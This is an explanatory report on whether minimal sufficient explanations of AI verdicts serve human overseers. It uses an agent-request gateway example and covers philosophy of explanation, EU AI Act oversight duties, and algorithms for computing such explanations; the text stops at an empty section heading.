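# Are minimal sufficient explanations what human overseers of AI need?

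## What a minimal sufficient explanation is and why it appeals to overseers

A minimal sufficient explanation of an AI system's output is a set of facts about the case that together guarantee that output, whatever else is true of the case. The set is minimal because removing any one fact breaks the guarantee. The idea belongs to explainable AI, the field that tries to help people understand how AI systems work. Most research on the idea since 2018 concerns classifiers, which sort cases into categories such as "approve" and "decline". Some of that research treats the minimal sufficient explanation as an ideal that other explanations fall short of.

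Marques-Silva (2022), in *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, describes the purpose of explainable AI as helping human decision makers understand what a system has decided, in settings such as credit, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. This report focuses on the *overseer*, a decision maker who must check, predict, correct or override an AI system. The *verdict* is the output the overseer wants explained.

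### A blocked request

Suppose a company lets an AI agent send requests to other computer services, and routes each request through a gateway, a program that either passes it or blocks it. The gateway takes account of four things: whether the payload (the data that the request carries) contains credentials such as passwords or access keys, whether it contains personal data, whether the destination lies outside the company, and whether the agent has elevated authorisation. It blocks a request if

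(credentials AND external destination) OR (personal data AND external destination AND no elevated authorisation)

and passes everything else. The agent now sends a request whose payload contains both credentials and personal data. The destination is external and the agent has no elevated authorisation. The gateway blocks the request, and an overseer wants to know why.

Reciting all four facts would be accurate but longer than it need be. The pair {credentials, external destination} already settles the matter: take the personal data out of the payload, or give the agent authorisation, or do both, and the gateway still blocks. Neither member of the pair can go, though. The set {personal data, external destination, no elevated authorisation} behaves in the same way. It too guarantees the block, and it too has nothing to spare, as these passing requests show:

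| Set | Fact left out | A request that agrees with the rest of the set and passes |
|---|---|---|
| {credentials, external destination} | credentials | harmless data to an external destination |
| {credentials, external destination} | external destination | credentials to an internal service |
| {personal data, external destination, no elevated authorisation} | personal data | harmless data to an external destination, without authorisation |
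| {personal data, external destination, no elevated authorisation} | external destination | personal data to an internal service, without authorisation |
| {personal data, external destination, no elevated authorisation} | no elevated authorisation | personal data, but no credentials, to an external destination, with authorisation |

### Sufficient, minimal, smallest

In general, let v be the case, with feature values v₁, …, vₙ, and let κ(v) be the verdict that the system κ gives it. A set S of features is *sufficient* if every possible case that agrees with v on the features in S gets the same verdict, that is, if κ(x) = κ(v) for every possible case x that has xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in S.

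Adding facts to a sufficient set keeps it sufficient, because every case that matches the larger set also matches the original. We can therefore check for unnecessary facts by removing one at a time, since if no single fact can be removed without losing sufficiency, no group can be either. A sufficient set with no unnecessary facts is called a *minimal sufficient explanation*. The standard procedure for finding one relies on the same property, going through the facts in turn and deleting each one that isn't needed.

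A minimal explanation may not be the smallest one. The four facts about the blocked request form sixteen possible sets, counting the empty one. Five of these sets are sufficient and two of the five are minimal, but only {credentials, external destination} is a *smallest sufficient explanation*, one with the fewest facts. Every smallest explanation is minimal, but the other minimal explanation here has three facts. The difference matters in practice because a procedure that deletes facts one by one may stop at the longer set. Finding a smallest explanation can take much more computation. Darwiche and Ji (2022) show in *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* that finding even one is computationally hard for a broad class of classifiers.

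Whether a set of facts is sufficient in "every possible case" also depends on which cases count as possible. Suppose the company's internal services reject credentials in payloads so early that no request carrying credentials to an internal service ever reaches the gateway. Then every request with credentials at the gateway is bound for an external destination, so {credentials} is sufficient alone. A rule like this about which combinations of facts can occur is a *background constraint*. Whoever computes the explanation has to decide whether to count combinations that are logically possible but never occur, and that decision changes the explanation the overseer reads.

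The *complete reason* for a verdict is a single formula that combines all its minimal sufficient explanations. For the blocked request, it is "external destination AND (credentials OR (personal data AND no elevated authorisation))". A *contrastive explanation* is a minimal set of facts that could be changed together to change the verdict. {External destination} is one, since the gateway would pass the same payload to an internal service. {Credentials, personal data} is another; if only the credentials were removed, the personal data would still trigger the block.

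### The premise that nobody prints

The pair {credentials, external destination} entails that the gateway blocked the request only when combined with the gateway's rule. The full argument has three premises: the gateway blocks any request that meets either of its two conditions, this payload contained credentials, and this destination was external. The conclusion requires all three premises and does not follow from any two.

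Such explanations usually give the facts and omit the rule that connects them to the decision. With a trained classifier there is little choice, because the rule is the entire model, which may consist of millions of numbers. The omission causes no problem for a computer that holds the model, but an overseer who does not know the rule has to trust that the facts lead to the decision.

The facts an explanation cites can also be wrong. "Credentials in the payload" is what a detector reported to the gateway, and the detector may have mislabeled a dummy key in a test file as a real one. The explanation would still be correct about the gateway, which blocks anything with that label and an external address, but it would not be evidence that the block was right.

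### From laws of nature to classifiers

For some decades, the leading philosophical account of scientific explanation was that an explanation is an argument of this shape. Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim gave the account its best-known form in 1948, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation* sets out their conditions. The premises must be true, and the statement of what happened must follow from them deductively. At least one premise must be a law of nature, and the derivation must fail without it. Philosophers call this the deductive-nomological model, "nomological" meaning roughly "lawful". For example, an astronomer can derive the future position of Mars from Newton's laws and the masses, present positions and velocities of Mars and the sun.

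Hempel argued in 1965 that a deduction brings understanding because it shows that the event "was to be expected" given the laws and the particular circumstances. An overseer might well want an explanation of a verdict to do the same, by showing that the gateway was bound to block given these facts.

The correspondence is close, with the verdict in place of the event, the cited facts in place of the particular circumstances, and the system's rule in place of the law. The AI case is easier in one respect. Hempel never found a satisfactory way to separate laws ("all gases expand when heated under constant pressure") from accidental truths ("all members of the Greensbury School Board for 1964 are bald"), and admitted that the problem had proved "highly recalcitrant". The problem hardly arises with a gateway, because the gateway runs its rule on whatever arrives, so the rule covers even requests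 that nobody has ever sent. The minimality requirement is stricter than the one in the 1948 model. Hempel and Oppenheim required that the derivation fail without the law; in a minimal sufficient explanation, it must also fail if any one cited fact is removed.

The computer scientists who arrived at the same form took their vocabulary from Boolean logic, the logic of AND, OR and NOT. An *implicant* of a formula is a combination of conditions that guarantees the formula is true, and it is *prime* if dropping any condition would remove that guarantee. Shih, Choi and Darwiche introduced minimal sufficient sets for classifiers in 2018, according to Darwiche and Ji, as "PI explanations" (PI for prime implicant). Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva called them "abductive explanations" in 2019, and they are also known as "sufficient reasons". Khan, Poupart and Black had used the term "minimal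 sufficient explanations" as early as 2009, for the recommendations of a planning system. In 2020 Darwiche and Hirth added the complete reason and showed that its prime implicants are exactly the minimal sufficient explanations.

Their example is a classifier that admits applicants to an academic programme on five yes-or-no features. An applicant called Luna passed the entrance exam, has good grades and work experience, comes from a rich hometown and has applied before. The classifier admits her, and the decision has four minimal sufficient explanations:

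- entrance exam, good grades, rich hometown
- entrance exam, work experience, rich hometown
- entrance exam, not a first-time applicant, rich hometown
- good grades, work experience, rich hometown

The rich hometown appears in all four lines of the list. If Luna had come from anywhere else and nothing else about her had changed, the classifier would have rejected her, so Darwiche and Hirth count the decision as biased. Someone auditing the classifier would learn something significant from this, but they could not have learned it from any single line, because each line gives the hometown the same status as the other two facts.

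### The case for the ideal

Marques-Silva dates the modern work to two research teams that independently sought a formal alternative to the mostly informal explanation methods of the time. His main complaint about those methods is that they come with no guarantees. Many are "model-agnostic", meaning they explain a system without looking inside it, and some fit a simpler model to the system's behaviour and offer that as the explanation. The resulting explanation can be consistent with opposite verdicts, and he cites one for a declined bank loan that applied equally well to an approved loan.

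"The request was carrying personal data to an external destination" is a plausible explanation of the gateway's block, but it is not sufficient. A request with both features can still pass if the payload contains no credentials and the agent has elevated authorisation. An overseer who relied on the explanation would wrongly expect the gateway to block that request too. A sufficient set of facts rules out this kind of mistake.

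Marques-Silva goes further and calls explanations that fit more than one verdict useless in practice. That seems too strong, because an explanation that holds in 999 cases out of a thousand could serve an overseer well, particularly if it is shorter than one that holds in all of them. Hempel himself accepted explanations that make an event highly probable but not certain, and researchers on formal explanation now study "probabilistic explanations", which trade some rigour for fewer facts.

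Brevity is a second attraction. Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017), in *Explainable AI*, report from earlier experiments by Tania Lombrozo that people prefer explanations that cite few causes, even over more probable ones, and more strongly than the evidence warrants. Designers should be wary of this bias, because a person can like a short explanation and still be misled by it. A minimal explanation can also be long. Minimality removes only the facts that aren't needed for the guarantee, so if a verdict depends on forty features, the minimal sufficient explanation contains forty facts.

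Minimality does ensure that an explanation contains no redundant conditions. These can appear even in explanations taken from a decision tree, a flowchart of yes-or-no tests that many people regard as self-explanatory because they can follow the path from the top and read off the reasons. If the gateway's rule were a tree that tested authorisation first, then destination, then credentials, the path for the blocked request would read "no elevated authorisation, external destination, credentials". The first item is redundant, since the gateway blocks outgoing credentials whether or not the agent has authorisation. An overseer who reads the path may well conclude that authorisation would have let the request through. Marques-Silva points to a series of results showing that the explanations people read off such "interpretable" models can be arbitrarily redundant, and argues that these models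 therefore need formal explanation as much as opaque ones do.

Finally, a program can check whether an explanation is sufficient. To test {credentials, external destination}, it searches for a counterexample, which would be a request that has both features and passes. If it shows that none exists, the set is sufficient, and the overseer need not rely on the judgement of whoever wrote the explanation. For the gateway, the search covers four requests. A classifier with hundreds of features has too many cases to list, but automated reasoners do not have to list them. Marques-Silva reports that SAT solvers, programs that decide whether some assignment of true and false values makes a logical formula true, routinely handle formulas with millions of variables.

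That figure describes only the solvers. It doesn't show that they can handle every AI system, because someone must first translate the system into logic. The earliest experiments on formal explanation also raised doubts about whether the approach was practical. Marques-Silva considers those doubts largely answered for several families of classifiers, including decision trees and random forests.

### An early objection

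Researchers give all of these reasons, and they concern properties of the explanation. Miller and colleagues criticised this habit in 2017, a year before the first PI explanations, arguing that AI researchers were building explanations for themselves and not for the people who would use them. As a rough check, they went through the reading list of a workshop on explainable AI. Of the seventeen papers on the topic, eleven cited no behavioural research on how people explain things. Fourteen of the seventeen had a method or model to evaluate, and ten of those used no data from human studies in the evaluation. The sample is tiny, and Miller and colleagues offer it only as an illustration.

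The same paper names Hempel and Oppenheim's theory as one of two that explainable AI should stop building on. Articles in the field still cited and used it, although cognitive and social scientists had long since stopped regarding it as a valid model of human explanation. Miller and colleagues say, without going into detail, that later researchers found the model inconsistent in many ways. The counterexamples are in the philosophical literature, where critics showed that a deduction from laws can be sound and still explain nothing.

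Defenders of minimal sufficient explanations can reply that a prime implicant isn't meant to describe how people explain things to one another. It guarantees the verdict and contains nothing unnecessary, whatever psychologists discover. That reply is adequate while only a computer uses the explanation, but findings about people matter once an overseer has to act on it. Miller and colleagues report that people seldom expect the whole cause of an event. They expect one or two causes, and favour those that are abnormal or within someone's control. The logical definition ignores both properties. {credentials, external destination} and {personal data, external destination, no elevated authorisation} both qualify, and logic can distinguish them only by their length. If agents in this company send credentials to outside partners every day by arrangement, but almost never send personal data, the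 longer explanation may be the one the overseer needed to see.

A short explanation with a mathematical guarantee could also make a mistaken block look better founded than it is. This matters because overseers sometimes accept a system's verdict when it is wrong, a failure that researchers call *overreliance*. Another worry is whether the explanation is *faithful*, that is, whether it cites what produced the verdict, since facts that guarantee a block need not have caused it. The definition achieves its purpose, but both worries bear on whether a minimal set of facts that guarantees a verdict is also what a person needs to check, predict, correct or override the system.

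## Decide what the overseer will use the explanation for

An overseer who asks why the gateway blocked a request may be deciding whether to release it. An engineer who asks the same question may want to stop the gateway from repeating a mistake. The pair {credentials, external destination} correctly answers both people, but it may help only one of them. Whether minimal sufficient explanations suit overseers therefore depends on which of at least four jobs the overseer is doing.

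### Four jobs at the gateway

An overseer may use the explanation to judge whether a particular verdict is right. She needs to know which facts the verdict rests on so that she can check whether they are true and whether they justify a block. Given {credentials, external destination}, she can open the payload and look at the key, which may be a dummy from a test file. Even if it is, she should look further before releasing the request, because the payload also contains personal data, which the explanation omits. The explanation succeeds if overseers who have it release more of the wrongly blocked requests, and uphold more of the rightly blocked ones, than overseers who don't.

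An overseer may also have to predict verdicts on other cases. Suppose an agent is due to send customer records to an outside auditor tomorrow, and she wants to know whether the gateway will stop it. The four yes-or-no features allow sixteen possible requests. The pair settles the verdict on the four requests that share both facts, while the longer explanation, {personal data, external destination, no elevated authorisation}, settles only two. In general, if there are n yes-or-no features and no background constraints, a sufficient set of k facts settles 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ cases, so a sufficient set with one fact fewer settles twice as many. Of the twelve requests that the pair does not settle, the gateway passes eleven and blocks one, which carries personal data but no credentials. An overseer who took the pair for the whole rule would get that one wrong. Her success at prediction is easy to measure by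 showing her new requests, asking what the gateway will do with them, and counting the correct answers.

To repair a system, an overseer needs to know what happened inside it. Suppose the gateway's program checks for personal data first and stops as soon as it has grounds to block. It would then have blocked this request without checking the credentials label. {Credentials, external destination} still guarantees the block, but an engineer who retrained the credentials detector because of that explanation would be repairing something that played no part in the verdict. An explanation used for repair succeeds if the repair removes the error, and others like it, without changing correct verdicts.

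The remaining job is to justify the verdict to the person it affects, or to help that person contest it. At the gateway, that person could be the employee whose agent sent the request. She wants to know why the gateway blocked her request and passed a colleague's, or what she would have to change. If the company tells her only about the credentials and the destination, she may remove the credentials and resend the request, and the gateway will block it again because of the personal data. The explanation succeeds if it lets her correct a false fact, dispute the rule or change the request, and if the company can answer her objection.

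### Who does which job

Few organisations give all four jobs to one person. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes three layers of oversight. In the real-time layer, people stop or override individual outputs before they do harm. In the systemic layer, developers watch the system over many cases and retrain or redesign it. In the compliance layer, officers enforce regulations and contracts. At the gateway, someone on duty would judge individual blocks, a developer would look for faults, and a compliance officer might have to defend the company's practice to employees or regulators.

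The framework treats oversight as effective if it makes harm less likely and less severe. An overseer can achieve this by taking over when the system fails or by detecting errors and overriding them. In the most demanding form, the human and the system perform better together than either does alone.

To monitor a system, overseers need to receive the right information, notice it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, they need the authority, skill and willingness to act, and an available intervention that addresses the risk in time. Explanations help mainly with monitoring, alongside system logs, uncertainty estimates and alerts. An overseer may understand why the gateway blocked a request and still lack permission to release it. Gaube and colleagues also warn that explanations guarantee neither understanding nor reliable intervention, and that badly designed oversight can create an illusion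 of control.

The framework grew out of a 2025 seminar, and its twenty contributors include Tim Miller and Liz Sonenberg, who criticised the neglect of human studies in 2017. The contributors tried it on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnostics by filling in a template for each. In the hiring case, this exposed a risk that two designated overseers would each leave the responsibility to the other. The framework can therefore reveal gaps in a plan, but nobody has yet measured whether using it reduces harm.

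### What EU law requires, and from when

The EU's AI Act makes oversight a legal duty for "high-risk" systems. These include hiring and credit scoring systems, listed in Annex III, and certain safety components of products covered by the laws in Annex I. Article 14 requires the provider, usually the company that develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, notice anomalies, stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on it, interpret its output correctly, override that output and stop the system. The article mentions interpretation tools but doesn't prescribe a particular kind of explanation. Its requirements cover judging verdicts and detecting faults. Another article deals with the person affected.

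Article 86, as reproduced in Prighter's *Post-market monitoring, information sharing and market surveillance*, applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of an Annex III system, other than a critical infrastructure system, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on someone. If that person thinks the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, the organisation must give them "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. A minimal sufficient explanation of the system's output could supply some of those elements, but it would not show a rejected job applicant whether the recruiter followed the system automatically or weighed its score against an interview.

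The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, left the wording of both articles unchanged but postponed the part containing Article 14 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. The stated reason is that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt from the Act's high-risk rules unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. For product-related systems, the European Commission may also limit Article 14 where product law already gives equivalent protection. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems had appeared by then, and it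 covers quality management. Designers therefore still have no official standard on what Article 14 requires of an explanation.

Article 86 was not postponed, so formally it has applied since 2 August 2026. However, it covers only systems that count as high-risk under Annex III, and the rules that classify them do not apply until 2 December 2027. The right therefore probably has no practical effect before then.

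Data protection law already gives people some rights over automated decisions, which the EU Court of Justice interpreted in case C-203/22. In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) showed legal experts several kinds of explanation for a credit decision and collected nine questionnaires and six interviews. The experts found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information. Whether they thought an explanation complied with the law depended closely on whether it allowed the person to exercise their rights. The group was small, but its members were in effect judging explanations by what the applicant could do with them, which is the test for an explanation meant to help someone contest a decision.

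### Why a responsible overseer needs reasons

Laws can make someone responsible for a decision without ensuring that the person knows enough to bear that responsibility. *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, Mantel and colleagues, 2022) starts from a view common among philosophers that people are directly morally responsible for an action only if they are in a position to know what they are doing. If someone turns on a light and unforeseeably electrocutes a neighbour, they are responsible for flicking the switch but not for the electrocution.

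The paper's main example is Herbert, a personnel manager who decides on job applicants with the help of an accredited system. The system recommends against April, a Black woman, because of a bias that Herbert has no reason to suspect. If he follows the recommendation, he knows that he is rejecting April, but he is in no position to know that he is discriminating against her, so he is not responsible for the discrimination. An explanation that cites April's college, hobbies and zip code could change this, because Herbert may recognise a historically Black college and a mainly Black neighbourhood and become suspicious. He can do so only if he already knows about the college and the neighbourhood, since a list of facts about April does not supply that knowledge.

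Herbert is in a worse position when he disagrees with the system. Suppose he had ranked April among his top three candidates, on good but inconclusive grounds, and the system leaves her out. The system may be biased, or it may have detected that people with her qualifications soon leave for better jobs. Without an explanation he can't tell which, so his decision is arbitrary either way. Baum and colleagues present this as a dilemma for anyone who puts a human in charge of an unexplained system. If the recommendation matches the human's judgment, or if the human's grounds are conclusive, the recommendation is pointless. If it conflicts with that judgment and the grounds are inconclusive, it undermines the responsibility the human was there to bear.

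They argue that Herbert needs the system's *motivating reasons*, the information it relied on, whether true or false. He can then compare these with the *normative reasons*, the facts that actually favour or oppose the decision. A dummy key that the detector labels as real can be a motivating reason for a block, but not a normative one. A minimal sufficient explanation that cites the credentials lets an overseer discover this kind of factual mistake, provided the label contributed to the verdict.

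A minimal sufficient explanation helps much less when the overseer accepts the facts but disagrees about how those facts bear on the verdict. Baum and colleagues want an explanation to state whether each fact supports the verdict, opposes it or alters the force of another fact, and how strongly. The set {personal data, external destination, no elevated authorisation} lists three facts as though they all worked in the same way. But the lack of authorisation matters only because authorisation would have cancelled the objection to sending personal data outside.

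Counterfactual explanations, which describe a change that would have altered the verdict, leave a similar gap. Suppose Herbert learns that the system would have recommended April if her mother had not bribed Yale to admit her. He still can't tell whether the system counts the bribe against April or just doesn't count her studies at Yale in her favor.

Baum and colleagues are less convincing on how to obtain reasons from an opaque system. They suggest building a simpler model that behaves like the original on similar cases and taking the reasons from that model. Marques-Silva complained that such models come with no guarantees, so Herbert might weigh reasons the system never used.

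### Whether accuracy could be enough

Baum and colleagues concede that Herbert could sometimes settle a disagreement with the system by comparing its track record with his own. Other philosophers think a good track record makes explanations unnecessary. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need!*, sets out their case before answering it. Durán and Jongsma hold that doctors may trust the dose a system recommends if the system is reliable, which requires both that it score well on tests and that experts regard its outputs as sensible indicators for the decision. London points out that medicine often lacks a causal understanding of the treatments it uses, and that preferring an explainable system to a more accurate one can leave diseases undiagnosed. Krishnan argues that auditors can find discrimination by examining the distribution of outcomes, without any explanation of the system.

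Buijsman replies on their own terms, by looking at outcomes. In high-stakes settings a person usually makes the final decision, and the person and the system together can do badly even when the system is good. He cites an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues in which people tried to spot deceptive hotel reviews. Without help they were right 55.5% of the time. With advice from a system that was right 86% of the time, they were right only 53.9% of the time, because they mostly kept their own answer when the system disagreed. Dell'Acqua found the opposite failure in a study of 181 recruiters. Those with a more accurate system put in less effort and did worse than those with a less accurate one.

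These findings are good evidence that accuracy alone does not ensure good decisions. They are weaker evidence that overseers need explanations, since training or a different division of labour might also help. Buijsman acknowledges that common explanation methods have brought little or no improvement in experiments. He argues that these methods did not produce understanding, since participants also became no better at predicting the system. That is plausible, but it does little to show that better explanations would improve decisions.

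A track record is also the wrong information for some jobs. If the gateway blocks 1,000 requests a week and 99% of its blocks are right, about ten are wrong, but the percentage doesn't help anyone find them. An engineer can't use it to locate a fault, and an employee can't use it to dispute a block. Buijsman stresses that people may accept the facts behind a decision but object to the reasoning, and they can't object to the reasoning if nobody can tell them what it was.

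His conclusion allows opaque systems, because he requires only that someone can explain the final decision. He describes a health insurer whose system pays clear claims automatically and refers the rest to employees, who assess them without its help and so can give reasons for every rejection. The company with the gateway could likewise have a person assess each suspicious request from scratch. The arrangement would work less well there, though. The insurer automates approvals, which customers have no reason to contest, and it can check a sample of them later. If the gateway wrongly passes a request, the credentials have already left the company.

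### Explanations that help the listener act

All of these arguments value explanations for what people can do with them. A more radical view holds that an explanation is good to the extent that it helps its listener act well. Jacqueline Harding, Tobias Gerstenberg and Thomas Icard developed an account in this spirit in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025).

A standard of this kind can be used to choose between minimal sufficient explanations on grounds other than length. Suppose the credentials label is wrong one time in five and the personal-data label one time in a hundred, while the destination and the authorisation are certain. If an overseer relies on {credentials, external destination} to uphold the block, there is an 80% chance that the facts she relies on are true. The longer explanation, which uses the personal-data label instead, raises that chance to 99%, so it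 serves her better even though it contains an extra fact. An engineer looking for unreliable detectors would learn more from the shorter one.

However, an explanation has to be true as well as helpful. If a colleague falsely tells the overseer that a thief has stolen the key, she may rightly keep the block in place, but she has not received a good explanation. It also matters whose aims count. If an intruder has taken control of the agent, the explanation that helps the intruder most is an exact list of what to change to get the data out. Usefulness is also harder to verify than sufficiency, because finding out whether an explanation improves someone's decisions usually requires a trial with people.

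For a designer, the practical step is to name the listener's job first and then ask for the property that matters most to it:

| Job | Question to answer | Sign of success | Property most needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge this verdict | Are the facts behind it true, and do they justify it? | The overseer upholds right verdicts and overturns wrong ones | Checkable premises |
| Predict other verdicts | What will the system do with a new case? | Her predictions match the system's verdicts | Generality |
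| Find and repair a fault | What in the system produced the verdict? | The repair removes the error and causes no new ones | Causal accuracy |
| Justify or contest the verdict | Why this verdict and not another, and what would change it? | The person affected can correct, dispute or change something | Contrast |

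## Compute a minimal sufficient explanation

A program that computes minimal sufficient explanations repeatedly picks a fact to try dropping and checks whether the remaining facts still guarantee the verdict. Picking the fact is easy and works the same way for a gateway, a decision tree or a neural network. The check can take a fraction of a second or time out after minutes, and it largely determines whether an overseer can get an exact explanation.

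### The deletion algorithm

The standard procedure, the deletion algorithm, starts with all the facts of the case. Together they are always sufficient, since only one case matches them all. The algorithm then goes through the facts one at a time and checks whether the others would be sufficient without this one. If they would, it drops the fact for good; otherwise it keeps it. For the blocked request, in the order personal data, authorisation, credentials, destination, the run looks like this:

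| Check | Fact to drop | Facts left without it | Still sufficient? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | personal data | no elevated authorisation, credentials, external destination | Yes | Drop |
| 2 | no elevated authorisation | credentials, external destination | Yes | Drop |
| 3 | credentials | external destination | No: harmless data to an external destination passes | Keep |
| 4 | external destination | credentials | No: credentials to an internal service pass | Keep |

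Four checks return {credentials, external destination}. One pass is enough, because removing more facts can't make an insufficient set sufficient. A case with n facts therefore takes n checks.

The order in which the algorithm tests the facts affects the result. If it had tested the credentials first, it would have dropped them, because the other three facts also guarantee a block, and returned those three as the explanation. Of the 24 possible orders, 16 lead to the pair and 8 to the set of three. A designer who tests the features in database column order decides, perhaps without noticing, which explanation overseers will read. Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *FAME*, which presents a method for neural networks, point out that choosing a good order is circular because it requires knowing which features matter, and the explanation was supposed to reveal that.

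Even with thousands of features, the algorithm can't safely test every fact at the same time and drop each one that the others can do without. In the blocked request, it can drop either the credentials or the personal data from the four facts, but dropping both loses the guarantee. A safe way to use fewer checks is to try dropping a whole batch in one check and split the batch only if the check fails. Another is to start from a smaller sufficient set, since Marques-Silva notes that the algorithm works from any sufficient set.

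### Checking whether a set is sufficient

If a system has few possible cases, a program can run the system on every case that matches the set. Eight cases match {credentials} at the gateway, but more than a billion would match a set that left thirty yes-or-no features open.

A solver avoids the list by searching for a counterexample. Write C for credentials, P for personal data, E for an external destination and A for elevated authorisation. To test {credentials}, the program asks the solver to make this formula true:

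C AND NOT [(C AND E) OR (P AND E AND NOT A)]

The solver can make the formula true by setting C to true and E to false. That assignment describes a request with credentials to an internal service, so {credentials} is not sufficient. To test the pair, the program adds E to the front of the formula. C and E must then both be true, which makes the bracket true and its negation false. No assignment can make the whole formula true, so the pair is sufficient.

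The difficulty of this search depends on the kind of system. For a decision tree, a program checks whether the facts in a set rule out every path that ends in a different verdict. If they do, the set is sufficient. The time this takes grows only in proportion to the size of the tree.

A random forest is a collection of decision trees that vote, so a counterexample must combine one path from each tree. The paths must be consistent with one another, and the vote must go the other way. *Trading Complexity for Sparsity in Random Forest Explanations* (2021) proves that checking sufficiency for a forest is coNP-complete. One counterexample shows that a set is insufficient, but no known method quickly confirms, for every forest, that no counterexample exists. Deciding whether a set is both sufficient and minimal also requires searching for a counterexample after each removal. *On Explaining Random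 Forests with SAT* (2021) proves that this problem is complete for the complexity class Dᴾ, which consists of problems that combine these two kinds of question.

These results describe the worst case, and real random forests are often much easier. A single call to a SAT solver can perform the check, and Marques-Silva reports that exact explanations of random forests have even taken less time to compute than heuristic ones. Worst-case hardness is therefore a poor reason to rule out exact explanations without trying them.

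Neural networks are a more serious problem because their inputs can take any value in a range, so a program can't list the cases. It has to rely on a verifier, a program that calculates upper and lower limits on the network's outputs. If the lower limit for the original verdict is above the upper limit for every other verdict, the set is sufficient. If the limits are too loose to tell, the verifier splits the problem into parts and tries again on each. The number of parts can grow exponentially, so practical verifiers stop after a fixed time and report the result as unknown.

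To make the problem manageable, researchers usually also ask only whether the verdict would survive small changes to the omitted features, rather than any change. In one of the *FAME* experiments, for example, the brightness of each omitted pixel in a picture of a handwritten digit may change by at most 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. A sufficient set then guarantees that the network would still classify the picture as a 7 if someone altered the rest of it that slightly. The guarantee doesn't extend to a different picture that happens to share those pixels, so an overseer can't rely on it to predict verdicts on new cases.

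### Why the smallest explanation is harder to find

The deletion algorithm stops at the first minimal set it reaches, which may not be the smallest. To show that a set is the smallest, a program must rule out every set with fewer facts. With 30 features, a five-fact explanation is the smallest only if none of the 27,405 sets of four facts is sufficient.

Instead of testing them all, a program can learn from its failures. Marques-Silva describes a method that begins with the empty set and asks a solver for a counterexample. Any sufficient set must contain at least one of the facts that the counterexample changed, since otherwise the counterexample would match the set. The program therefore records those facts, proposes the smallest set that includes at least one from each record so far, and asks again. On the blocked request, it could proceed as follows:

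1. It proposes the empty set. The solver finds that the same payload would pass if it went to an internal service, so every sufficient set must contain the destination.
2. It proposes {external destination}. Harmless data would pass, so the set must also contain the credentials or the personal data.
3. It proposes {personal data, external destination}. An authorised agent sending personal data without credentials would pass, so the set must contain the credentials or the lack of authorisation.
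4. It proposes {credentials, external destination}, the only pair that satisfies all three requirements. The solver finds no counterexample, and the program stops.

The method can't end at the longer explanation, whatever counterexamples the solver finds. But the number of rounds has no convenient limit like the n checks of the deletion algorithm, and each round requires finding the smallest set that meets all the requirements, which is itself a difficult problem.

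Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel (2025), in *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models*, summarise how the difficulty of finding an explanation depends on the type of model. A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. Its smallest explanation is easy to find by taking the features that contribute most to the verdict, in order, until the rest can no longer reverse it. For a decision tree, finding a minimal explanation is fast but finding a smallest one is NP-hard. For neural networks, computer scientists believe that finding a smallest one is harder still, because the program must find a set for which no counterexample exists, and even checking one candidate is hard. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, prove that for a network with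 n inputs, even guaranteeing a set within a factor of almost √n of the smallest is just as hard.

### How far exact methods reach

Exact explanations take little computation for systems like the gateway. Recent experiments show steady progress on neural networks, but only on small ones so far. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) first ran the plain deletion algorithm on three image classifiers. It took an average of 208 seconds per image for handwritten digits, about half an hour for pictures of everyday objects and six and a half hours for traffic signs.

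They then merged neurons that behave alike into a smaller network, which outputs ranges that contain the original network's outputs. A set of facts that is sufficient for the smaller network is also sufficient for the original. If the program finds a counterexample in the smaller network, it tests it on the original. The fact must stay in the explanation if the counterexample holds there too. Otherwise, the program must undo some of the merging. This reduced the times by 41%, 36% and 56% and produced the same explanations.

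The exact approach fails differently on larger networks, where the verifier runs out of time. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, explained a network with 230,000 nonlinear units and 17 million parameters, far smaller than a large language model. They gave the verifier a minute per check. For a picture of a digit, the procedure took about four hours on average and kept 452 of the 784 pixels. It kept each one only because the verifier had run out of time. The set was sufficient, but the procedure had not shown that any pixel in it was necessary.

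Their alternative sorts the pixels into three groups: those the verifier has shown to be unnecessary, those whose change can alter the verdict, and those it could not decide. In later checks, the program also lets the undecided pixels vary, which makes counterexamples easier to find. For the same digits, this took about 74 minutes and left 207 pixels in the second group and 249 in the third. Labeling pixels "unknown" is useful to an overseer, but the second group needs careful wording because a pixel can belong to it when it alters the verdict only in combination with undecided pixels. The paper's nine-feature example includes such a feature, which the ordinary procedure drops.

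*FAME* gives up some minimality for speed. It calculates a cautious upper limit on the combined effect of a batch of features and drops the batch if that effect is too small to change the verdict. The result is always sufficient, but may include features that a more precise verifier would have removed. On one traffic-sign network, it returned 322 features in 7.4 seconds on average, while an exact method returned 338 in 185 seconds. A set with no proof of minimality can therefore be smaller than a minimal one, in this case because the exact method had tested features in an unlucky order. Boumazouza and colleagues also produced the first explanations of this kind for a ResNet, a deeper type of image network, where exact methods were impractical.

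In all these image experiments, the explanations contained hundreds of pixels. A person can see such a set as a highlighted region, but can't check its members one by one as the gateway's overseer can.

### Accepting a weaker guarantee

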